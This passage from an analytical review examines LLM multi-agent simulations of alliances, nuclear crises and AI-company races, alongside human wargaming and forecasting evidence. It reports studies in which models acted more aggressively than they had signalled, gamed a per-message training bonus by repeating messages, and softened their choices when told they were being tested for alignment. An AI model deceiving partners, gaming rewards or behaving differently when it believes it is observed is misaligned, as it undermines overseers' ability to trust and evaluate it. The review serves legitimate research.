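| Step-by-step reasoning, then a preference | 58.4% | 0.74 |
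| Analysis of each group's skills, gaps, likely results and coordination costs, then a preference | 73.2% | 0.86 |

When the groups were random, 28.3% of the episodes were stable.

A group can break up if one agent changes its mind. Suppose a stable result depends on five close decisions, roughly the number Guo and colleagues estimate for six agents. If an agent repeats its choice 86% of the time, all five decisions would hold in 47% of cases. At 64%, they would hold in only 11%. Under the simplest prompt, one agent kept joining and leaving the same group.

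An agent that consistently prefers the wrong group will move there and stay. Guo and colleagues counted a grouping as stable if the agents said they did not want to move, even if they would have been better off elsewhere. By the formula the researchers used to value groups, every agent would have done best alone. One of the GPT-4 agents, for example, would have scored 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. Yet under the most detailed prompt, the average group had about two members.

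The experiment does not show how much accurate preferences would have helped, because prompts that made the agents more consistent also made their preferences more accurate, and the two rose closely together. The definition of stability also favors consistency because it depends on what the agents say they want.

All the models date from early 2024. Newer ones may be more consistent, but larger groups would make the task harder. With the most detailed prompt, the share of stable results fell from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten. Groups of only Claude or only GPT-4 agents were more stable than mixed groups, but groups of only Llama agents were less stable.

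### Do agents learn to appeal to a common enemy?

An agent trained to win at Diplomacy might learn to seek alliances by pointing out a shared enemy. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes like this in two training runs of Qwen3, an open-weight language model. The model improved in one run but not in the other. The training rewarded it mainly for gaining supply centers, with a small bonus for each message it sent, but not for keeping promises.

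The researchers fed transcripts of the games to another language model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text, such as royal titles or ultimatums. The researchers used the features that became more active in later transcripts to form hypotheses about how the trained agent's behavior was changing. One hypothesis was that the agent increasingly used "us vs them" language about shared enemies to build alliances.

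To test the hypotheses, the researchers showed people two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. Without a hypothesis, people were right about half the time. With the hypothesis about common enemies, they were right 75% of the time, an improvement of 27 percentage points.

The test shows that people can recognize the behavior, but it is weak evidence that training made it more frequent. It used only five pairs of extracts for each hypothesis, and the researchers chose extracts in which the behavior was likely to appear. If a reader expects appeals to a common enemy to become more frequent, and the late extract was chosen because it contains one, the reader will pick it correctly even if such appeals are no more common than before.

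In a test with three language models as judges, a single feature related to common threats and appeals to consensus improved the judges' accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.337). Other patterns passed the same test, including dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" and speaking like Napoleon. The judges' extracts were selected in a similar way, so these results have the same weakness.

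The researchers also proposed that the agent became more deceptive during training. This hypothesis did worse, as people who read it were right only 25% of the time, less often than without it. But deception is hard to see in a short extract, because a reader would need to see both the promise and the later attack.

A firmer finding is that the agent learned to send the same message repeatedly, which earned it the small bonus each time. It also began repeating entries in its private diary, although it got no reward for that. Diplomatic language may therefore increase during training for reasons that have little to do with diplomacy.

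Yan and colleagues also gave an untrained copy of Qwen3 a prompt describing ten of the behaviors, with examples, and had it play France. It scored 43.65 on average, 14% more than the 38.20 it scored without the prompt. They report this difference as clearly significant, but given the averages and spreads they list for ten games in each condition, it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Appeals to a common enemy were only one of the ten behaviors, so the experiment cannot show whether those appeals won France any allies.

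## What do language models do when cast as governments or AI companies?

Researchers who cast language models as governments or AI companies in a crisis have to invent the world in which the crisis happens, whereas those who use Diplomacy inherit rules that are decades old. The researchers' design choices determine whether the players can form an alliance at all.

### How researchers build the simulation

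In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built an early simulation that later studies adapted. Eight players run by language models each lead a country named after a color for 14 one-day turns. Each player gets a short description of its country's history and goals, loosely based on those of a real country. Some countries want to change the world order, and others want to keep it.

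The player also reads a description of the world, including each country's latest changes in GDP and military capacity and a history of the game so far, with other players' secrets removed. It writes up to 250 words of private reasoning and then picks up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. It can send any number of messages, either to one country or to the whole world. All players' choices become known at the end of the day.

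In the adjudicator, fixed rules adjust each country's numbers after every action, and a separate language model summarizes the consequences so that players can read them before their next turn. Rivera and colleagues used the same model for these summaries in every simulation so that differences between simulations would come from the players. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers also need to repeat each simulation.

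All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in some way, often suddenly. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. But a single model played all eight countries in each simulation, so the results cannot show whether different models would trust each other.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models choose from a list of actions that included strikes on civilian targets. Over 90 simulations, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), in which models play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, includes a consent check that stops one player from forcing another to act. Games with alliances need a similar rule when players describe their moves in their own words, because otherwise a player could declare that another country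 had joined its side and the adjudicator might accept it.

### A nuclear crisis with allies who cannot act

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games, with 329 turns in all. Each game has two players: Alpha, which has more nuclear weapons, and Beta, which has a larger army and a leader who takes more risks.

In each turn, each player assesses itself and its rival, predicts the rival's next move, and then chooses a signal and an action. The signal announces what the player intends to do, but the action may differ. Both players choose at the same time from a ladder of 30 steps, which runs from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each step has a number that the players cannot see. Proposing a ceasefire is −15, returning all forces to their starting positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100 and a tactical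 nuclear strike is 450.

Whoever picks the higher number gains territory, and the gain grows with the gap between the two numbers. A large enough lead wins the game outright. An action at the nuclear steps has a 5–15% chance of going further than the player intended, and the rival cannot tell that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When models played each other without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight and Claude won two of six. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, but an accident raised it to all-out war.

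How often the models did what they had signalled gives some indication of how far a partner could trust them. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced in a little under three quarters of turns, and Gemini did so in half. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time when little was at stake, but when it chose actions in the middle of the escalation ladder, 70% were more aggressive than it had announced. A partner that judged Claude by its record at low stakes would therefore have been misled when the stakes rose. But Claude was signalling to an enemy, and it might treat an ally differently.

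Allies appear only in the text of the scenarios, to put pressure on the player. In one of the seven, three allied nations will reconsider their security commitments if the player backs down, and four regional partners may defect to the rival. Nobody plays these countries, and no rule allows them to defect. A player therefore loses only territory by backing down and gains no allies by standing firm.

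The same text led to very different games, depending on which models were playing.

| Players in the alliance scenario | Highest step reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities (850) | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a homeland base (575) | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125) | 40 |

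No model chose any of the eight steps below 0, which range from symbolic concessions to surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring takes more territory from players who make concessions. If the rival launches a full conventional assault (step 80), a player that returns to its starting positions (step 0) loses territory based on the gap of 80 between the two moves. If it proposes a ceasefire (step -15) instead, the gap is 95 and it loses more. Because the score doesn't reward peace itself, the proposal would help the player only if it made the rival less aggressive in later turns.

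The players could not see the numbers, but they could see territory changing hands. In one game, GPT-5.2 described territory as the only measure of victory. The alliance scenario also discourages concession by telling players that they will lose their allies if they back down. A version of the game that rewarded a truce would show whether the models really cannot concede.

The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios' wording. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, as Payne acknowledges. In one deadline scenario, players read that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. GPT-5.2 may have become more aggressive because time was short, because of this wording, or both.

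### NATO and its strongest member

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates a conflict within an alliance, the US push to acquire Greenland, an autonomous territory of fellow NATO member Denmark. Eight models took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada, with six models in each game.

A game lasts five rounds. In each round, every player simultaneously picks one of eight actions. Four are peaceful: making an offer, appealing to an institution, appealing to values, and conceding. The other four count as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric, and threatening to leave or weaken an alliance.

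Before running the simulation, Adl and Williams worked out what theory would predict. In their simplest model, the US either offers a partnership or applies pressure, and Denmark either accepts or resists. In each pair of payoffs, the US payoff comes first.

| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| **US offers partnership** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **US applies pressure** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

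The US does better by applying pressure, whatever Denmark does. Denmark's best reply to pressure is to accept, because it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Denmark therefore needs outside help, most obviously from the rest of NATO.

Each ally would prefer to let the others confront the US. If n other allies are already resisting, out of a total of N, an ally compares two payoffs:

joining = value of upholding the norm and helping Denmark − K / (n + 1)

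staying out = value of avoiding a quarrel − shame × n / N

K is the total burden of resisting, which the resisters share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that K is 6 and there are ten other allies. Upholding the norm and helping Denmark are together worth 3 to each ally, avoiding a quarrel is worth 2, and full shame subtracts 2.

| Other allies resisting | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
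|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 0 |

An ally will resist if it expects at least three others to do so, but not if it expects only two. Each ally that joins makes resisting more attractive to the rest. If everyone expects the others to do nothing, nobody resists and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 2.45 if they all resisted together. An ally that commits early reduces the number of others still needed, and Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's spending on Arctic defense as this kind of commitment.

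The simulation cannot test this tipping point directly, because one model plays all of NATO and no member has to guess what the others will do. As indirect evidence, Adl and Williams note that games that open with military posturing tend to become more escalatory, while those that open with offers tend to stay cooperative. But the scenario could also explain this pattern, since the players read the same one in every round, and one that encourages escalation in the first round would probably encourage it in later rounds too.

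They also expected escalation to rise when Russia was told to act as a spoiler, because a spoiler should make it harder for the other players to stay united. Instead, it fell from 22.2% of actions to 16.1%. They still count this as support for the mechanism, arguing that an obvious spoiler may bring the other players together. The comparison is a weak test if the theory can explain both a rise and a fall.

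The clearest result is that models escalated more when the prompt presented US coercion as a real possibility. Under that prompt, 28.6% of actions were escalatory, compared with 10.7% under a neutral prompt. The share rose for all eight models, least for Claude Opus 4.7 and most for Kimi K2.6.

When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, 10.9% of actions were escalatory. Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercion. But this prompt replaced the one about coercion rather than adding to it, and its result was about the same as the neutral prompt's. A fourth, mixed prompt, which apparently contained both messages, is a better test. The averages for all the English games imply an escalation rate of roughly 25% for the mixed prompt, assuming that Russia was a spoiler in about half the games. If that estimate is right,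 legal language did little to offset coercion when the prompt contained both.

### Working out preferences from choices

Adl and Williams also tried to infer what each model cares about. They gave each action a score with five parts:

score = α × own gain + β × effect on the other side − γ × inequality − δ × norm broken − η × promise broken

The effect on the other side counts positively if that side has just been friendly and negatively if it has been hostile. The method assumes that a model chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. It then finds the five weights that make the model's actual choices most likely.

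If a model appeals to an institution three times as often as it applies economic pressure, the appeal's score must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If economic pressure would gain the model an extra 0.5 but break a norm, and the two actions are otherwise alike, then δ − 0.5α = 1.1. Weights of α = 1 and δ = 1.6 fit this equation, as do α = 2 and δ = 2.1. The model's choices among the other actions help decide between these pairs.

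By this method, Claude Opus 4.7 gives the most weight to norms (4.64). Kimi K2.6 has a negative weight (−1.17), as if it preferred to break them. The sizes of these numbers are unreliable. When Adl and Williams tried the method on artificial data with known weights, the average error was between 56% and 106% of the whole range, depending on the weight, so they rely more on how the models rank.

The weights also explained behavior poorly. According to the theory, cooperation is possible when 3β + 4γ is greater than α. All eight models meet this condition, and Kimi K2.6, which escalated most, meets it by the widest margin.

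A larger problem is that much of the data may not come from language models. Adl and Williams report 3,604 completed games, but when they checked the 3,615 files in their archive, they classed only 2,185 as containing real responses from the models. Another 1,160 appeared to come from a stand-in program that produces artificial responses, and 270 were unclear. All the games classed as real were in English, but the English results above also include 317 artificial games, as well as rounds in which a model failed to respond and the software recorded a cooperative offer for it.

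These problems undermine the finding about peaceful acquisition. Adl and Williams counted a game as a peaceful acquisition if the US never escalated against Denmark, Greenland or everyone at once, and Denmark or Greenland either conceded to the US or gave up an equivalent amount of value. After they removed games with failed responses, 58 of the remaining 3,080 met this definition, or 1.9%. But 49 of the 58 were in Danish or Chinese, and none of the games in those languages were classed as real. Of the 2,037 games in English, nine met the definition, or 0.4%.

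DeepSeek V3.2 played the US in 32 of the 58 games, and Adl and Williams present its repeated sequence of moves as a strategy that most other models never found. At least 23 of those 32 games were in Danish or Chinese, so the evidence that DeepSeek is unusually good at finding a peaceful deal is very weak.

### Models that play their own developers

In an open-source simulation from 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model play the companies that built them. The four companies compete for computing power, money and influence, and each turn represents a year.

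Nobody plays the governments of the US and China. Each government has a stock of resources and four scores for its values: how far ahead it looks, how transparent it is, how much risk it accepts and how democratic it is. A company can lobby its government to shift these scores, or build infrastructure that gives its country more computing power. The government cannot bargain, refuse or demand anything in return. It can nationalize computing power only if the designers have scheduled this as an event.

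At the start of a turn, each country's computing power grows and any scheduled event takes place. The companies can send each other short messages. Each company then writes out its reasoning and proposes up to two actions without seeing the others' proposals. It can lobby, build infrastructure, buy computing power, invest money, build influence, try to shift any company's values or reduce a competitor's influence.

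Three juries, each made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini, do most of the judging. One reviews the proposals before they take effect, and a company that still breaks the rules after two revisions loses its turn. Another rates the world's prosperity from 0 to 100 and scores each company separately on how well aligned its behavior was. The third updates the governments' values by at most five points a year.

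A company's overall score combines its alignment score with another score calculated by formula, and the result depends heavily on the weights. In the invented example below, one company races for resources and the other holds back.

| | Racing company | Cautious company |
|---|---|---|
| Formula score | 80 | 50 |
| Alignment score | 40 | 75 |
| Overall, if the formula counts for 70% | 68 | 57.5 |
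| Overall, if the formula counts for 30% | 52 | 67.5 |

The designers saw the companies buy computing power and invest when the formula counted for more. When alignment counted for more, the companies sent more honest messages and bought computing power with more restraint. So the designers' choice of weight can make AI companies look competitive or cooperative in the simulation.

Runs in which the companies used the message channel ended with higher prosperity scores. Talking may have helped the companies cooperate, but the channel was always open and the models chose whether to use it, so something else could have caused both the talking and the higher scores. In some runs, for example, the designers scheduled a breakthrough in alignment research, which made the companies more cooperative. The jury may also rate a world higher simply because its companies talk to each other. The designers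 could test these explanations by closing the channel in a random half of the runs and having people rate the outcomes without seeing the messages.

The companies' messages could not produce a treaty because the game has no action for signing an agreement, sharing computing power or punishing a partner for breaking its word. The players were also always truthful about their actions, so nobody could pretend to cooperate while racing in secret. The runs lasted only three turns, which left little time to build or lose a reputation. The designers say they cannot draw conclusions about long-term stability, and they are considering adding contracts with verification and penalties to later versions.

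### What each design allows an alliance to be

| Simulation | Who plays | What an alliance is | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Two rival states | Part of the scenario's text | The text says allies may defect, but they never act |
| Adl and Williams | Five governments and NATO | A membership that comes with the role | A player can threaten to leave, but NATO cannot split |
| The developers' simulation | Four companies | Moves that companies agree on by message | A company can change its mind, but it cannot hide what it does |

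None of the three simulations could show rivals negotiating a new alliance and then deciding whether to keep it. The closest they could come is in the developers' simulation, where two companies could agree to reduce a third company's influence in the same turn, but that coalition would last only one move. The older design by Rivera and colleagues has more room for alliances in some ways, because each of its eight countries can send private messages to any other and aim actions at particular countries. It would be more informative if different models played the countries, the available actions included a treaty, and the researchers recorded which promises the players kept.

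These limits also make conflict between the players harder to interpret, because a player that cannot make an agreement may fail to cooperate even if it is willing to. The same caution applies to Chupilkin's three-player attack game.

Even a choice that looks strategic may be a mistake. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Humans Are More Diverse*, using a much simpler game where two to five models play AI companies in a race. In each round, a company develops its system either safely, or unsafely but faster. The company that is ahead when the race ends wins a prize of 100, but it may lose everything, and the risk depends on how many of its rounds were unsafe.

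Suppose two companies develop safely for nine rounds. They tie, share the prize and end up with 59 each. If one of them had made a single unsafe choice, it would have won the whole prize. Even if developing unsafely in all nine rounds carries a 60% risk of losing everything, doing so once carries a risk of only about 7%, and the company's expected result would be 103. A model that always develops safely in this game may care about safety, or it may have lost track of the score or failed to do the calculation.

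Pham and colleagues found that models could recall the rules well but still track the race and calculate expected payoffs poorly. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the required answer format, could change their later choices under the same rules. In a crisis simulation with several countries, dozens of actions and a long history, a model has far more to track.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the wording. In the developers' simulation, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled as jurors with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits, and newer models solved the problem. Claude, GPT and Gemini are also on every jury that rates their own play, while DeepSeek's model is on none. Claude improved the most over its starting position, but because Claude was also a judge, it is hard to know how much of that improvement came from its play. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*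 avoids this problem by keeping the judge separate from the models that play.

Payne's simulation and the Greenland study use fixed rules instead of a jury to turn actions into results. This prevents a judge from favoring its own model, but it builds the researchers' assumptions into the results. Payne's ladder, for example, counts a ceasefire proposal as a step toward surrender. Checking such assumptions would require comparing simulated results with real events, but *GPS-Bench* (2026) points out that researchers rarely do this.

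## How well do games and simulations predict real decisions?

Researchers and governments use games to find possibilities, train people, test causal claims and forecast decisions. A game can do one of these well and another badly, so whether it is good evidence depends on what it is used for.

Playing a game once can be enough to find a possibility, as long as the real parties could make the same move. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Wargame Handbook* (2015), players often discover that they have to make decisions nobody had anticipated. Heritage Foundation (2026) ran AI simulations after an exercise in which 15 people played out a nuclear conflict between the US and China. It concluded that a limited nuclear war could settle into a fragile standoff, with both sides tempted to escalate but keen to avoid all-out war. Simulations can support the claim that such a standoff is possible,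 but they don't show how likely it is.

Showing that a game works as training requires evidence that people who played it do better at some later task than similar people who did not. Realism matters less. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, notes that a designer who wants players to worry more about nuclear escalation may build a very different game from a researcher who wants to measure the risk. A game in which things go wrong unusually often may train players well but produce misleading data.

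To find out whether the defection check in Intelligence Rising encourages cheating, a researcher would need to randomly assign groups to play with or without it and keep everything else the same. If the check raised the share of games with cheating from 40% to 60%, the researcher would need about 97 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 900 hours of play, more than four times as much as the designers' study covered.

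Forecasting is the most demanding use of games because it requires comparing the games' outcomes with what people later did and with what simpler methods would have predicted.

### Role-play against expert judgment

The most direct tests come from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. He describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. In the role-play, they behaved so differently from how they thought companies should behave that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had been right.

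Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested role-playing as a way to forecast decisions in six real conflicts. He gave people a description of each conflict, usually disguised, and a list of three to six possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, judged which decision was most likely. Game theorists used their expertise to answer the same question; Green emailed 558 of them, and 21 sent usable forecasts. In the role-plays, each student read one role, met the other parties and negotiated until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision was its forecast.

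In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in which the parties had not interacted. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
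| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

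Students who acted out a conflict predicted the real decision correctly twice as often as game theorists who thought about it. More experienced game theorists did no better. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and those with five or more were right 29% of the time.

Repeating the role-plays improved accuracy further. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common choice. But repetition only removes errors due to chance. Most groups that role-played the artists' protest reached the wrong decision, so running more groups would only have made that decision look more certain.

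The advantage of simulation seems to come from the interaction between players. In *Role Thinking*, researchers asked people to imagine themselves in each party's role and predict the decisions in nine conflicts. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and novices 33%, compared with 28% for random choice. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. An expert imagining how Beijing would respond to a pause is therefore doing something quite different from a team negotiating with people who play Beijing.

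Structured comparison with similar past conflicts is a cheaper alternative to role-play. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) found that experts who used this method forecast decisions correctly 45% of the time.

### Criticism and replies

Two commentaries, one by Erev and colleagues and one by Goodwin, suggested that some conflicts might suit game theorists better than others, so Green chose the three extra conflicts to resemble cases that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists did better on these, at 39%, but the role-players scored 63%. The role-players made 49% fewer errors than the game theorists in the four conflicts the game theorists found easiest, and 45% fewer in the four they found hardest.

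Another objection is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. They typically spent well under an hour on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that they built formal models. His results are therefore a poor guide to how well a worked-out model, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, would predict decisions, and better evidence about the quick opinions of people who know such models.

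The lists of options are a more serious weakness. Green mostly compiled them after the conflicts, so the right answer was always on the list, and the role-players had seen the list before they started. Nobody could write such a list for an AI crisis with the same confidence. Some outcomes were also hard to score. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and for three of the eight conflicts most of them thought no option fully matched the outcome. He then scored the forecasts from 0 to 10 by how useful they would have been. Role-play averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

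Armstrong (2002) gave the strongest published defense of Green's study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. He argued that the design had, if anything, favored the game theorists, since they had volunteered and their names would appear in print. But Armstrong had a stake in the result. He had collected the role-play data for three of the eight conflicts, and he had told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. In his own reply to the critics, *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) called for advocates of game theory to repeat the research.

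The results are encouraging for tabletop exercises, but they have limits. Only the dispute between Iraq and Syria involved governments close to war, and none of the eight forecasts was about which of several parties would side with each other. The role-players also worked from an accurate description of a real situation, whereas players in an AI exercise work from an invented scenario. Even a perfect role-play of that scenario would forecast only what people would do if it came true.

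Role-play can be useful even when its most common result is wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a publisher and the institute behind a forecasting journal. Unaided judgment gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-play gave 42%. Both methods made an agreement the most likely outcome, but the contract was cancelled, and role-play would have given a much better warning.

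### Realism and control in experimental wargames

Political scientists have tried to make wargames work more like experiments. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* (2022) that the main strength of wargames is ecological validity, meaning how closely behavior in a test resembles behavior in the real world. Players are immersed in a situation, deal with other people and face the consequences of their decisions. Some are officials or officers who resemble the real decision-makers more than typical survey respondents do.

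Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise wargame designers to "strive for realism, not prediction". Tecott finds this hard to reconcile with their hope of using wargames to test theories, since a theory about what causes a decision also implies something about when it will happen. Her point seems right if the prediction is a probability based on many games. She also notes that their central claim, that behavior in a wargame resembles behavior in office, still needs testing.

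Games that give researchers more control are usually less realistic. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed using online games to collect large, repeatable datasets on human decisions. Their group's game, SIGNAL, has three fictional countries, whose players can trade, attack, form alliances and promise to defend each other with nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether smaller, more precise nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, so only some games include these weapons.

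*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains how the design supports such a comparison. The researchers randomly assign players to conditions and change only one condition at a time, and the online version records every move and message. Fixed rules replace the human adjudicator. Thousands of people have played, across hundreds of games.

In exchange, SIGNAL loses most of the realism of a tabletop exercise. Players are not immersed in a detailed crisis, do not deal with professional policymakers and cannot invent moves that the software doesn't allow. A similar game about AI could test whether private messages between developers lead to more secret deals, but it would be much less useful for discovering what those deals might contain.

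### What can distort the result

An adjudicator's beliefs can decide a game before anyone plays it, and repeating the game with the same adjudicator does not correct for this. An adjudicator who doubts that inspections work may let treaties fail in nearly all of 20 games, and again in nearly all of the next 20. Tecott adds that adjudicators work quickly and out of the players' sight, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want. Outsiders often cannot check their decisions. Reddie (2024) notes that wargame data is rarely open and that designers often treat their designs as intellectual property. He also lists bias toward the sponsor as a concern.

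Players who volunteer for a game about AI may also differ from officials, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Someone who fears advanced AI might be more willing to pause development, but also more willing to attack a rival that refuses to. Green's data allows a small test of whether players need to resemble the people they play. In eight of the 17 groups that played the steel company's managers, he gave the chairman's role to a natural leader and the financial roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups made the right forecast, as did five of the other nine. Matching players to roles didn't appear to help, but there were far too few groups to be sure.

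Players in a game have far less to lose than leaders in a crisis. Low stakes do not always make forecasts inaccurate, since Green's students had little at stake and still predicted pay disputes well. But as Tecott says, it is a much bigger step to assume that players would think as policymakers do when millions of lives depend on the decision.

A game's rules can also encourage conflict. Letchford and colleagues' remedy is to give players a range of options, including some that would count against the researchers' hypothesis. If a game rewards territory but not peace, as Payne's nuclear simulation does, or ends before anyone can retaliate, as Intelligence Rising does, players may attack mainly because of the rules.

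Finally, most exercises are run too few times to rule much out. Suppose that none of 17 independent games produces a lasting alliance between the two companies. If such alliances form in 16% of all plays, the chance of seeing none in 17 games is 0.84¹⁷, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 16%, or about one in six.

| Independent games without the event | Highest rate that remains plausible |
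|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 299 | 1% |

These rates apply only to games with the same rules and the same kinds of players and adjudicators. They don't put a limit on how often the event would happen in the real world. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. If one facilitator judged them all, or if players had heard how earlier games went, the true limit would be higher.

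### Comparing model players with people

Researchers could run far more games with language models, if the models played as people do. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with teams of national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in many individual actions. The models are now old, so the study's method is more useful than its findings about them.

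The comparison by Solopova and colleagues, in which models matched student groups about half the time at best, is more recent but harder to interpret. Each student group played one party and heard the first-round results before choosing again. Under the published prompt, a model decides for every government, in both rounds, in one answer. That task is closer to the one in *Role Thinking* than to role-play. The difference may also explain why agreement fell in the second round, since the students were reacting to results that the models had not seen.

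Gemini made the same choice as the students in 34 of 63 first-round decisions. Solopova and colleagues do not report how often two groups of students would agree with each other, so it is unclear whether this is a good match. Even a close match would not show that a model chooses as a minister would, because the human players were students.

The six models resembled each other slightly more than they resembled the students. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, the models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 when the researchers added the students. All six mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and seldom argued in terms of defeating a rival. A simulation run entirely by such models may leave out leaders who do think in those terms, and such leaders matter a great deal in a crisis.

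### Telling a model that it is being tested

A model's choices may also depend on whether the situation looks like a test of its values. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts described 32 possible wars by setting five features to either low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated each war ten times, then ten more times with an added sentence telling it that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

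That sentence reduced the average rating for willingness to fight from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models' ratings fell, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 5.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factors most affected the models' ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models, and civilian deaths had the largest effect for the other three. With it, civilian deaths came first for 12 models, mainly because the reasons for going to war counted for less. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the chance of success and support at home had much less weight than before, while the weight on civilian deaths had barely changed.

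Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence was also unusually blunt, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model only suspects a test. Still, the results give researchers good reason to run a crisis simulation under several descriptions of its purpose. If a model playing State A attacks when the prompt describes a strategy game but holds back when the prompt mentions values, neither result alone measures how that model would advise a government.

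People also know that they are in a game, and may try to look wise or bold in front of their colleagues. Nobody has shown that this knowledge affects people and AI systems by a similar amount, or even in the same direction, so we can't assume that the two effects cancel out when we compare their decisions.

### A thousand runs are not a thousand leaders

Every run of a model uses the same weights, so repeating a run reduces the influence of chance but does not add a new person with a different history. If a model has a habit of distrusting rivals, a thousand runs will measure that habit precisely, but they won't measure how common it is among heads of government.

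Statisticians have a formula for this. If n runs share a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the share of all the variation in behavior that comes from who is playing, as opposed to chance within a single run. If ρ is 0.2, a thousand runs of one model are worth about five independent players, and no number of further runs would raise that above five. Running five different models 200 times each would be worth about 25. Even this assumes that the models are a fair sample of leaders, which they are not.

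Chupilkin's study contains 12,800 ratings from only 20 models. If all the ratings were independent, the 13.4-point drop would have a margin of error of roughly half a point. Chupilkin allowed for the small number of models, which raised the margin to about 2.8 points. The drop is still larger than this margin, but many smaller effects would not be.

Green's 105 role-plays with human players covered only eight conflicts, so the fairest test is to count the conflicts in which role-play predicted decisions more accurately than game theorists did. Role-play was more accurate in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of that result.

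### Checks that would make a result credible

In Intelligence Rising, governments tend to wait until the race is nearly over before they try to take control of a developer. This pattern may only reflect the game's design. Researchers could test this by removing the companies' early advantage in research, adding turns after the first top-level system appears, or letting governments act more often. If governments still waited under most of these changes, the pattern would be more believable.

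Researchers can test adjudicators without running more games. They could give the same written moves to ten adjudicators with different views on AI and have each decide the results separately. If seven ruled that a takeover succeeds and three that it fails, every conclusion that depends on the ruling should reflect that uncertainty.

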